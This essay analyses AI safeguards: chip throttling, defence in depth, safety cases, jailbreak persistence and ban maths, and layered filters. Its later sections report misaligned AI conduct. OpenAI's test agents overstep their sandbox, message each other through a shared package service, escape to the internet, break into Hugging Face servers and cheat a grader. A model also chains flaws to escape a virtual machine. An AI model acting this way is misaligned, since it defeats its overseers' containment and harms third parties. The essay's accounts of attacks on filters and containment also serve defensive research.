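Brown and colleagues also tested a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that helps identify a stolen copy. They found that it required few resources and was reasonably robust. The watermark raises the thief's risk after the theft but doesn't stop the weights from being stolen.

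### Slowing the chip

Limits can also be built into the processor. In July 2026, Ma and Forzani proposed circuits that would slow AI work on a chip without shutting the chip down.

A language model first processes the whole prompt, which takes a great deal of calculation. It then writes its answer one token at a time, and spends much of that time waiting for data to arrive from memory. Different parts of the chip limit the speed of the two phases, so the proposal has separate controls for them:

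| Control | Phase it slows most | Performance lost at the strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Shrinking the cache, a fast store of recently used data that the whole chip shares | Reading the prompt | 80% |
| Delaying requests to the cache | Writing the answer | 80% |
| Limiting how often the cache responds | Reading the prompt | 66% |
| Limiting access to the small memory inside each processing core | Reading the prompt | 63% |

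Each control would add at most about 10,000 one-bit storage elements, which is negligible on a modern AI chip. The three that slow prompt reading took full effect within about 80,000 clock cycles, less than a ten-thousandth of a second. These results come from a detailed simulation of an Nvidia A100, and nobody has yet built the controls into a real chip.

A chip throttled to 20% of its normal performance takes five times as long to do the same work. That would do little to stop someone who wants a dangerous recipe, because a 1,000-word answer that normally takes ten seconds would take 50. Throttling is more useful against an agent in the middle of a long cyberattack, because defenders could have five days to respond instead of one. But the agent might move its work to other chips, so the operator would have to throttle those too.

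The throttle can only help if something detects dangerous behaviour and orders the chip to slow down. Ma and Forzani leave detection to other researchers. They suggest that the order could come from circuits on the chip or from a trusted outside authority, with a cryptographic check to stop an agent or intruder from forging or altering the order.

Their survey of other hardware limits shows that few of those intended to control AI are in use:

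| Hardware limit | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Restrict the processing performance of chips sold to certain regions | In force in the United States |
| Trusted execution environments | Keep a program and its data separate from other software on the same machine | Available on existing processors, with wider use in AI governance proposed |
| Clock and cache controls | Slow part of a chip or reserve some of its cache | Available on some chips, mainly to manage power and workloads |
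| Licences built into a chip's firmware | Make the chip's use depend on a valid licence | Proposed |
| Verifiable reporting | Let outsiders check what AI work a chip has done | Proposed |
| Emergency shutdown | Stops the whole chip, including harmless work | Proposed |
| Dynamic throttling | Slows AI work while it is running | Proposed and simulated |

Export controls restrict who can buy powerful chips. They don't limit what an agent can do on a chip its operator bought legally, so for now almost all restrictions on that agent are in software and the network.

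## The view that the two differ only in degree

Someone with enough resources could defeat several of the hard barriers described so far. Someone with the right documents can teach biology to a model that never learned it, and a patient thief can copy a model's weights despite a cap on outgoing data. Perhaps, then, friction and hard barriers differ only in degree. On this view, every real barrier can be defeated with some amount of resources, and people call a barrier impossible to defeat when nobody has enough.

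The view is strongest when it looks at the attacker's goal instead of a single method. A burglar who wants the money in a vault doesn't mind whether it comes through the door or from a bribed guard. If the available routes cost *c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃ and so on, the price of the harm is

min(*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃, …)

Closing one route completely makes the effort it requires infinite, but an attacker can still succeed with finite effort while any other route is open. A defender should therefore ask how much effort the easiest remaining route takes, and whether any one barrier is absolute matters little.

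### Safes, ciphers and random addresses

The safe industry treats security as a matter of degree. UL, an American testing organization, rates burglary-resistant safes by how many minutes they withstand skilled testers. A TL-15 safe must withstand hand tools and portable power tools for 15 minutes. A TXTL-60 safe must withstand tools, cutting torches and explosives for an hour. Neither rating means that a safe is impossible to open, and a sensible owner picks one by estimating how soon the police would arrive.

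Breaking encryption has a price too, because enough guessing would find the key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. If a dollar bought a billion billion guesses, trying half of those values would cost about $1.7 × 10²⁰, more than a million years of the world's economic output.

The one-time pad is a real exception. This cipher shifts each letter of a message along the alphabet by a secret random amount, and uses a new amount for every letter. Suppose an eavesdropper intercepts "LI". The message could be "GO", with shifts of 5 and 20, or "NO", with shifts of 24 and 20. Trying all 676 pairs of shifts produces every two-letter message exactly once, and nothing in the intercepted text favours one over another. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, proved in the 1940s that this holds for messages of any length:

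P(message | intercepted text) = P(message)

Unlimited computing power is therefore useless against the cipher. The difficulty lies instead in producing and protecting the key, which must be random, secret, as long as the message and used only once. Soviet officials reused some of their pads in the 1940s, which let American codebreakers read some of the messages. A spy can also photograph the pad. The one-time pad disproves the claim that enough resources can overcome any barrier, but people can still buy or steal the secrets it protects.

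Randomized memory addresses are harder to classify. Each time a computer starts, it loads the kernel, the core of its operating system, at a random place in memory. An attacker who finds a flaw that allows writing to memory then doesn't know where to write. Carlini and colleagues call this a hard barrier, but they also explain that an attacker can get past it by using another flaw to read memory and find the address. They report nearly a dozen cases in which Claude Mythos Preview chained two to four flaws into a working attack on Linux. In one case, the model found that the kernel exposes one of its addresses by design.

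Calling randomization a hard barrier makes some sense, because improving the write flaw does not reveal the address. But the address is only a secret, so defeating the barrier takes roughly as much effort as finding a flaw that leaks it.

### How the price changes as attackers improve

The best reply to the degree view accepts that barriers have prices and asks what the attacker is paying for. Part of the price is skilled thinking, such as reading code or inventing new wordings. The rest is whatever thinking cannot replace, such as equipment, computing power or a person inside the building. Let *L* be the cost of the thinking and *M* the cost of everything else. If AI makes skilled thinking *k* times cheaper, the price becomes

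*L*/*k* + *M*

Suppose one safeguard takes $40,000 of expert work and $500 of computing to defeat, and another takes $500 of expert work and $40,000 of equipment. Each costs $40,500 to defeat today. If expert work becomes 100 times cheaper, the first will cost $900 to defeat and the second $40,005. Someone who compared only today's costs would have rated them equally strong.

Expert work in computer security has already become much cheaper. Carlini and colleagues say Mythos Preview wrote attacks in hours that professional testers said would have taken them weeks. It also found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The search took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

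Guessing a random key is almost entirely *M*, because a clever attacker guesses no better than a stupid one. Even if computing became a thousand times cheaper, the search above would cost more than a thousand years of world output. A missing network cable is similar, because no program can send a message over that connection until someone plugs in a cable.

This suggests a sharper criterion than whether a safeguard can be defeated: a safeguard is hard to the extent that defeating it still takes great effort as attackers become more skilled. This criterion is a synthesis, not an established definition, although Carlini and colleagues' warning about tedious defences comes close to it.

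| Safeguard | What a direct attack needs | How far cheap expertise lowers the price | A way around the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary-resistant safe | Tools and time alone with the safe | A little | Learning the combination |
| Refusal training | A wording that works | A lot | Using a less guarded model |
| Randomized addresses | A flaw that reveals the address | A lot | Attacking a system that doesn't randomize them |
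| 128-bit key | About 10³⁸ guesses | Hardly at all | A flaw in the encryption software |
| One-time pad | Nothing works | Not at all | Stealing the pad |
| No network connection | Someone on site to connect the machine | Hardly at all | Persuading someone who is already there |

The criterion classes encryption as a hard barrier, as most people would expect, whereas the test of whether more effort eventually succeeds classes it as friction. Randomized addresses are a hard barrier under that test but friction under the criterion. Filtering dangerous text out of a model's training data falls in between, because an attacker has to pay for training material, but better models may need less of it. The size of the price still matters, since a $20 fee for a new account is the same for a genius as for anyone else but stops very few determined people.

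The last column of the table shows the main difficulty, which is that skill can make a barrier easier to bypass even when attacking it directly is as hard as ever. Carlini and colleagues report flaws in the world's most popular cryptography libraries that would let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt messages without guessing a key. In an attack on the FreeBSD operating system, Mythos Preview needed two facts about the target machine. It could have tried about 4.3 billion combinations to guess them, but it found that some servers would reveal enough to work out both in reply to a single request from a stranger.

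There may also be a better direct attack that nobody has found. No one has proved that guessing is the fastest way to break the ciphers in common use, and a large quantum computer could in principle search for a 128-bit key in about 2⁶⁴ steps. Even the missing cable is a safeguard only as long as the staff don't connect one. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) considers AI systems that get their way by manipulating people, and better models may be more persuasive. A claim that a safeguard will stay as hard to defeat therefore has to cover the ways around it as well.

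### Defence in depth

If no single barrier can be trusted completely, the natural policy is to use several, which engineers call defence in depth. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* that AI developers were adopting this policy to limit the damage when one safeguard fails. They compare the safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, which all have holes but let an attack through only where the holes line up. The slices are training, filters on the deployed product, monitoring after release, and society's ability to withstand harm.

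Each layer on a route adds to the effort an attacker needs, but the attacker still chooses the easiest route. A layer is therefore most useful when no route avoids it. Linux shows how well layers can work. Mythos Preview found many flaws in its kernel that an attacker could trigger from another computer, but after several thousand scans it had not turned any of them into a working remote attack, which Carlini and colleagues attribute to the kernel's layered defences. The attacks that succeeded started from an account on the machine.

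Layers help much less if their prices all fall together. Ten layers that each take $4,000 of expert work cost $40,000 to defeat, or $400 if expertise becomes 100 times cheaper. Adding one layer that requires $20,000 of equipment keeps the total above $20,000 however cheap expertise becomes. (Whether the chances of getting through can simply be multiplied is a separate problem, because layers often fail together.)

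OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, applies defence in depth to the whole life of a model. OpenAI had tightened its rules after a July incident in which a research model escaped its isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The fullest summary of the document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four layers. OpenAI trains the model to behave as intended, which it calls alignment. It isolates the model by limiting the files, tools and networks the model can reach. It blocks dangerous requests and actions, and it monitors for unusual behaviour. The balance between the layers changes as more people use the model:

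| Stage | What the model can reach | Main layers |
|---|---|---|
| Research | An isolated environment without internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by employees | The internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, classifiers and monitoring |
| Public release | Whatever its users connect it to | Alignment, classifiers and investigation afterwards |

OpenAI relies on isolation during research because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Models at this stage have not finished their safety training, and some experiments are very large. In one, OpenAI put 10,000 agents to work on a famous mathematical problem. Three boundaries surround each model: a sandbox that limits its permissions, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary that cuts the cluster off from the internet.

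These boundaries consist largely of software and settings, so they are weaker than a physical disconnection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings of the company's red-teaming agents. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not claim its environments were impossible to breach.

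When a breach occurs, such as a model reaching the internet, the monitoring system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a switch that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The switch also stops the output if the control system goes down, so an attacker can't keep the model running by crashing that system.

Much of the isolation disappears when employees start using a model for real work. OpenAI tests alignment before that step, and again more widely before public release, but the remaining layers are mostly friction by either definition. The layers whose difficulty depends least on skill therefore weaken as the model goes from a few users to millions. Vetted access is a partial exception, because OpenAI limits its models' strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities to approved users.

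### How a safety case argues for each layer

A developer with several imperfect layers has to show that together they are good enough. Other industries do this with a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) treats safety cases as a long-term aim and says that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be difficult because each new level of AI capability brings surprises.

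*Safety Cases* (2024) divides the possible arguments into four types:

- **Inability:** the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting.
- **Control:** the system could not cause one while certain measures are in place.
- **Trustworthiness:** the system could cause serious harm but behaves well.
- **Deference:** credible AI advisers judge the system to be safe.

A developer who had filtered a dangerous subject out of the training data would make an inability argument. The evidence would include tests in which skilled people retrain the model or give it documents, and the argument would have to state what those people could not obtain. A developer relying on isolation would make a control argument, supported by a list of every connection and the results of escape attempts. A developer relying on alignment would make a trustworthiness argument, which is the hardest to support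 because good behaviour in tests may not continue elsewhere.

*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* predicts that inability and control arguments will fail for sufficiently advanced systems, since both require the system's abilities to stay below some threshold. Control arguments usually assume that the testers attack at least as well as the model would, which is hard to defend once the model rivals human experts. This is a serious problem for a sandbox but less so for a missing cable, because an inspector can check for a cable without outwitting the model.

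Friction needs a different argument, because the developer admits that some attacks will succeed. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how to build one for a hosted model. Testers measure how long it takes to get harmful requests answered, and the developer adds that time to the attacker's schedule:

*p*ₐ(*r*/*Q* + *E*) = *p*ᵦ(*r*/*Q*)

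Here *r* is the number of requests the attacker needs answered, *Q* is how many an unguarded model would answer per day, and *E* is the number of days spent evading safeguards. The functions *p*ᵦ and *p*ₐ give the chance of success for a given amount of time spent, before and after the developer adds safeguards. The developer then estimates how many attackers would persist for that long.

Suppose an attacker needs 200 answers and an unguarded model provides ten a day, so the work takes 20 days. Evading the safeguards adds 100 days, for a total of 120. Of the 100 people who try each year, 60 would persist for 20 days but only five for 120, and each person who finishes has a 10% chance of causing $10 million of damage. The safeguards therefore cut the expected damage from $60 million a year to $5 million. If the same people would have caused $2 million of damage a year without the model, the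 model adds $3 million a year, which the developer compares with the limit it has set.

The estimate depends on who the attackers are assumed to be. Clymer and colleagues assume novices with less than $30,000, and call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs. If an AI agent could find the jailbreaks in one day instead of 100, the work in the example would take 21 days and nearly all of the $60 million would return. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the developer to keep testing after release, buy jailbreaks on black markets as an attacker might, and fix or restrict the model within a month if the risk is on course to exceed the limit. In their example simulation, the risk crossed the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared. The argument works poorly for harms that need only a few requests, because the developer would have no time to react.

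Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases generally start too late. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and that a lack of crashes in testing is only part of the evidence. They want the safety case to begin before training and continue until the developer retires the system. OpenAI's reviews between stages move in this direction. The evidence they want would go beyond a round of jailbreak tests just before release and include, for example, a decision to keep weapons research out of the training data.

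## Whether friction holds against attackers who keep trying

An attacker who never stops will eventually get past a safeguard that lets through even a small share of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a thousand attempts is 63%.

A stronger safeguard delays this outcome but doesn't prevent it. For any small *p*, it takes about 1/*p* attempts to reach the same 63%, so reducing *p* to a tenth of its value makes the safeguard last for about ten times as many attempts. That matters a great deal to someone typing each attempt by hand, but much less to someone running a program overnight. Friction can still hold if something ends the attempts early, but it fails sooner if the attacker learns how to raise *p*.

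### What bans change

Suppose an operator notices each failed attempt with probability *d* and bans the account. An attempt can then succeed, with probability *p*, or fail and lead to a ban, with probability (1 − *p*)*d*. Otherwise it fails unnoticed and the attacker tries again. Unnoticed failures change nothing, so the chance of succeeding before a ban is

*p* / [*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*]

With *p* at 0.001 and *d* at 0.05, this is 0.001/0.05095, so an operator who notices only one failure in 20 reduces the attacker's chance of success from near certainty to about 2%.

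| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Success before a ban if the operator notices 1% of failures | 5% of failures | 20% of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 36% |

When both probabilities are small, the result depends almost entirely on their ratio, so doubling the detection rate helps about as much as halving the share of attempts that get through.

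The 2% chance of success applies to one account. An attacker who can open new ones has an even chance of success after 35 accounts and will need 51 on average. At the earlier prices of $20 an account and ten cents an attempt, bans raise the average cost of a success from $100 to about $1,100. That would put off most casual misusers but not a funded group. If the operator ties each account to a verified person and keeps banned people out, each attacker's chance stays near 2%, although a criminal could still buy or steal someone else's account.

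Bans are more effective when an attacker needs many answers. Twenty separate successes would use up about 1,000 accounts, which would cost $20,000. A universal jailbreak removes most of that cost, because the attacker pays for the search once and can then reuse the result.

Attackers can also practise on their own copy of an open-weight model, where nobody is watching and *d* is zero, and wait to try the guarded system until they have a promising method. A method that works one time in three gives them a 91% chance of succeeding before they are banned, even if the operator still notices 5% of failures.

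If the attacker is an AI agent working around its own restrictions, *d* is the chance that a monitor notices. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that let the UK AI Security Institute and others monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they expected.

### Repeating a method and changing it

In these calculations, every attempt has the same independent chance of success, which is rarely true of real attempts. If testers find that one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, every attempt might have that chance, or one method in 1,000 might always work while the rest never do.

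If so, someone who repeats one method a thousand times will almost certainly fail, while someone who tries a thousand different methods will find the one that works and can then use it every time. The tests would show the same average in both cases. Persistence is therefore most dangerous in an adaptive attacker, who uses each failure to choose what to try next.

Most published tests use a fixed collection of known attacks rather than attackers who keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let attackers adapt to 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original tests of most had found success rates near zero. In a contest with more than 500 participants, people got past the defences in every scenario tested.

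The original figures may have been accurate, since the defences did stop the attacks their developers had tried. But a developer who tunes a defence against known attacks and then tests it on similar ones learns little about how it will hold up against new ones. Nasr and colleagues conclude that a test can never show that a defence is robust. Passing a test shows only that the testers failed to break the defence, which is stronger evidence when they were skilled and tried hard.

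Their study doesn't measure how much friction the defences provide. The researchers gave the attackers plenty of computing power to find out whether each defence could fail, not what resources an attack would require. They also tested mostly research prototypes, one at a time, whereas the large AI companies run several layers of defence together. The resources needed for a jailbreak vary widely between those companies.

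Nasr and colleagues still see some value in filters, which are easy to install and block unsophisticated attackers. They object to treating such defences as comparable to encryption. A defence that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours is much weaker than one that no existing computer could break. If the cluster has 100 chips that each rent for $3 an hour, the attack costs $7,200. Many novices could not pay that, but it is a small expense for a criminal group.

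### When layers fail together

Developers often add a second layer to make *p* smaller. If a filter on requests and a filter on answers each let through one harmful attempt in 100, it is tempting to multiply the two and conclude that one in 10,000 gets past both. The correct calculation is

P(passes both) = P(passes the first) × P(passes the second, given that it passed the first)

The two calculations agree only if the layers fail independently. If half the attempts that fool the first filter also fool the second, one in 200 gets through. Filters trained on similar examples tend to make similar mistakes, so a developer should test the second filter on attacks that have already beaten the first.

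Even independent layers may add less than expected if an attacker can work on them separately. If two layers each let through one attempt in 100, an attacker who has to beat both at once needs 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which layer blocked an attempt might need 100 to beat the first, then another 100 to beat the second while reusing what worked on the first. If 5% of failures lead to a ban, the first attacker loses about 500 accounts and the second about ten. With a third layer of the same strength, the first attacker would need a million attempts and the second 300.

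In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) tested a system they built from open-weight models, with filters before and after a model trained to refuse. On a set of questions about catastrophic misuse, conventional attacks never succeeded, but an attack that targeted the layers one at a time succeeded 71% of the time. Another such attack, developed on a different system, succeeded 33% of the time.

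Commercial systems may do better, since companies probably use larger models and train their filters more thoroughly. But McKenzie and colleagues allowed their filters to block up to 15% of harmless requests, which is too many for any popular product, so a company would need to set its filters more leniently.

The 71% result also required the attacker to know which layer blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues recommend hiding this by making all refusals look the same and take the same time. They also advise companies not to build their filters from publicly available models, because attackers could practise on those. The 33% result suggests that hiding the layers would help, but some attacks would still get through.

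### Cheaper attacks on software

Attackers can practise even more easily on ordinary software. They can search a copy of an operating system or browser for flaws in private, with no account to lose, and test whether an attack works. Many of its protections were useful mainly because they took an expert a long time to get around.

In the April 2026 tests, Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in Linux that developers had already fixed. The model chose 40 that seemed exploitable and, for each, tried to write an attack that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine. More than half the attempts succeeded. One took half a day and cost less than $1,000. Another, which had to combine two flaws, took less than a day and cost less than $2,000.

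The same tests show how suddenly *p* can change. Anthropic's earlier model, Opus 4.6, had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. The test left out some of the browser's protections, but the same ones for both models. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked Mythos Preview to work overnight on finding a way to attack a program, and had a complete, working attack the next morning.

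The price of a successful attempt can make an attack look cheaper than it is. The run that found the old flaw in OpenBSD cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which of the thousand runs would succeed. An attacker who wanted that flaw would have had to budget up to $20,000 for the whole search. Even that is cheap for a flaw that would let someone repeatedly crash machines across the internet.

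Security researchers Bruce Schneier and David Lie thought these examples proved less than they seemed to. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, they called the examples a "highlight reel" and noted that Anthropic had not published a false alarm rate. If a model reports thousands of flaws that don't exist, experts still have to sort through its reports. They also noted that a security company, Aisle, had reproduced many of the examples with smaller public models. If so, Mythos Preview was less exceptional than it seemed, but attackers already had access to much of what it could do.

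Later results largely answer the concern about false alarms, because AI agents showed that the flaws they found were real by using them to take over test machines. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a single $1.2 million run in which agents confirmed 948 flaws in Linux that let an ordinary user take full control, and wrote a fix for each. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that the agents built a working attack for every flaw, at about $1,280 each.

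The price per flaw is close to the April figures, but OpenAI's figure includes the cost of finding the flaws, while in April the model started from flaws that were already public.

### Where friction has held

Linux also provided some of the best evidence in favour of friction. In April, its layered defences kept Mythos Preview from breaking in over a network, despite thousands of scans.

That evidence became outdated about six months later, in October, when Anthropic's *Discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities in critical, real-world software with Claude* (2026) described an unreleased model that had broken into Linux over a network without the victim clicking on anything. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026), the attack needs no login and lets the attacker run any command. It works only on servers that accept multipath TCP, a feature that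 lets one connection use several network routes.

The condition matters because a program has to ask for multipath TCP before a server will use it. The layers still protect many machines from this attack. But the April result shows only that one model failed, and a stronger one succeeded before the end of the year. A defender who relies on such a result should repeat the test whenever a more capable model appears.

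In *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues tested whether AI models resist attacks better when they reason for longer before answering. They varied how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned and how much effort the attacker made. In one task, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem while part of the text was meant to make it give a wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question from a web page that contained planted instructions.

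On tasks like these, where the right response was clear, longer reasoning usually made attacks less successful, and in many cases the success rate fell towards zero. The models had no special training against the attacks. Longer reasoning also generally improves a model's ordinary work, whereas many other defences make it worse.

Attackers' success rate on misuse requests did not fall as the model reasoned for longer. They often found a version of a request that the rules did not clearly forbid, and even human reviewers often disagreed about whether an answer was harmful. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge and its safety rules to the law. More time helps a judge apply a clear law but does not remove the loopholes in a vague one.

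Extra reasoning is therefore more promising against prompt injection than against requests that have both good and bad uses, because in a prompt injection the model can compare the instruction with what its user asked for. It also costs the defender more than the attacker. If it added a tenth of a cent to each of a billion requests a day, the operator would pay $1 million a day, mostly for harmless conversations.

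Companies have also made jailbreaks considerably harder to find. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* says that the time the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold between model generations. An AI model that searched 40 times as fast as those experts would cancel the improvement.

### When friction is enough

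Friction can be enough when attackers get few attempts, run a real risk of getting caught, can cause only repairable harm, and face a defender who fixes weaknesses faster than attackers find new ones. A safeguard need not meet all four equally well. For example, unlimited attempts may be tolerable if the harm is easy to undo.

A limit on attempts can make a weak barrier effective. A bank card's four-digit code has only 10,000 possibilities, but a thief who gets three guesses has a 0.03% chance of finding a random one. The same code would be nearly useless if a computer could keep guessing. An AI service has to limit each attacker's attempts, not just each account's, because an attacker can open new accounts.

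Detection reduces the advantage of persistence, but even if an operator catches every failure, each attacker still gets one attempt, which succeeds with probability *p*. If *p* is 0.1%, a thousand attackers with one attempt each have the same 63% chance of at least one success as a single attacker with a thousand attempts. Popular services therefore need a low *p* as well as good detection.

How low an attacker's chance of success needs to be depends on the harm. If 50 people attack a service each year and each has a 2% chance of succeeding before being banned, one succeeds each year on average. That may be acceptable if the result is a $10,000 fraud that a bank can reverse, but not if one success could start an epidemic. Relying on friction to prevent an epidemic is more defensible if the attacker needs help with dozens of separate steps.

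The speed of repair matters because a bypass is only useful until someone closes it. Suppose an attacker needs *S* days on average to find a bypass, and the defender then needs *R* days to close it. If the attacker starts searching again only after each repair, the attacker has a working bypass for this share of the time:

*R* / (*S* + *R*)

If an attacker takes ten days to find a bypass and the defender takes one day to repair it, the attacker has a working bypass 9% of the time. That rises to 91% if the search takes one day and the repair takes ten. An attacker who keeps searching while the current bypass still works, and saves any others they find, can raise the share further.

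A company can update a model on its own servers quickly, but software on other people's machines is much harder to fix. On 15 October, Linux developers published a fix for the flaw behind the October attack. According to The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026), the fix was available to at least some users of several versions of Linux by 29 October, but not to users of Ubuntu or Red Hat Enterprise Linux, two of the most widely used versions. Firmware, the software that starts a computer, can take even longer to fix. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that a fix for a flaw in code underlying most server firmware could take months to reach servers.

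Carlini and colleagues point out that publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw is. In their tests, Mythos Preview could turn public information into a working attack in half a day. The attacks they described needed a permission that most well-protected machines switch off, so this speed would not apply to every flaw. Still, a two-week delay leaves attackers far more time than such an attack requires.

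Defenders may eventually gain the advantage in software. They can use the same models as attackers to find flaws before release, and each flaw they fix leaves one fewer to find, as long as new code doesn't add more. Carlini and colleagues expect this in the long run, after a difficult transition. Defenders have less reason for hope with jailbreaks, because a request can be worded in so many ways that blocking one may leave plenty of others.

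| Situation | Limit on attempts | Risk of getting caught | Speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model with verified users | Strong, if banned people cannot return | Substantial | Hours to weeks |
| Hosted model with anonymous accounts | Weak, since new accounts are cheap | Moderate, but the penalty is small | Hours to weeks |
| Agent that reads the open web | Weak, since anyone can plant text in many places | Low for an outsider | Depends on who runs the agent |
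| Software that attackers can copy | None during the search | None until someone uses the attack | Days to months |
| Open-weight model | None | Only through what the attacker does elsewhere | No repair for copies already downloaded |

The table leaves out whether the harm can be repaired, because that depends mostly on what the attacker wants. A hosted model with verified users could rely on friction against most fraud and harassment. With an open-weight model, friction still deters people who won't make the effort to remove the safeguards, but offers very little protection against more persistent attackers.

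## Whether hard barriers hold against capable AI agents

Isolation should work where friction fails, because an agent with no route to the internet gains nothing by retrying. In 2026, however, several organisations discovered that agents they had tried to confine could reach the internet. What each case shows about hard barriers depends on whether the agent broke through one or nobody had built one.

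### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI measures its models' hacking skill with a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. In July 2026 the company ran the test on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a research model it did not plan to release. It switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking to see the models' full ability. To contain them, it relied on sandboxes with no direct internet access.

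The agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service on its own network that could download software from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents got out through this service.

The problem began two months earlier, during training. On 12 May, an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. It could do this without hacking because many agents shared a login that let them write files there. Other agents found such notes and added their own, so agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart were exchanging messages. By 26 May, agents had also found a flaw that let them reach the internet through Artifactory.

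In early July the agents used Artifactory so heavily that it crashed. Security staff rebuilt it, blocked the weaknesses they had found and withdrew the shared login. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. A day later, agents were online again through the rebuilt service and had set up a new message board.

The technical report that OpenAI published alongside its summary describes how, on 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet. The company's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then got out through Artifactory.

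Agents in several test runs guessed that Hugging Face might store solutions to their tasks. Between 10 and 13 July, they collected login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and used them, along with flaws in the company's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running commands on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours.

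OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. OpenAI had earlier warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and saw agents reaching the internet. In late June, responders traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

The agents were under unusual pressure. ExploitGym's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some of those may be impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that a model had solved before. Agents with larger reasoning budgets also used the board more. Both patterns suggest that agents turned to the board when they were stuck.

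Many of them had already obtained the hidden code by cheating. But they had read in the test's published paper that the grader would also check how they found it, so they went on attacking Hugging Face to pass this check. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include that check, so the extra effort did not improve their scores.

### Three escapes from a virtual machine

OpenAI's agents had a convenient service to attack, but a virtual machine with fewer connections should be harder to escape. People who run untrusted programs have long treated virtual machines as a strong barrier. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes a test of this assumption at the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg told GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, that it was in a hacking contest and had to break out of a virtual machine to read a file.

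After about an hour, the computer running the virtual machine froze. The model had written an attack on a flaw in the computer's operating system that had become public a few weeks earlier. Dinaburg counts this as the first escape, although the attack crashed the computer before the model could read the file.

Dinaburg installed the latest updates and tried again. This time the model combined two flaws in the software that gives the virtual machine its network connection. Developers had already fixed both, but the fixes had not reached Dinaburg's version of Linux, in one case apparently because nobody had labelled the flaw a security problem.

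For the final round, Dinaburg rebuilt the virtual machine's software from the newest source code and left out all unneeded features. The model worked for about 12 hours, abandoned several approaches, and then escaped by combining three previously unknown flaws with one that developers had fixed elsewhere. Installing updates promptly would have prevented the first escape, and distributing fixes faster would have prevented the second, but most of the flaws used in the third had no fix to install.

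The set-up favoured the model in some ways. Dinaburg started it outside the virtual machine and gave it a login to the inside, because a crash would otherwise have ended its work. The computer also ran an older release of Linux with some processor protections switched off, although the model found those weaknesses too unreliable to use. Access-control software, an additional layer of defence, stopped the model's attack on a vulnerable printing service on the computer. Because the model had instructions to escape, the test measures its ability to do so rather than its inclination.

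### Tests that were online

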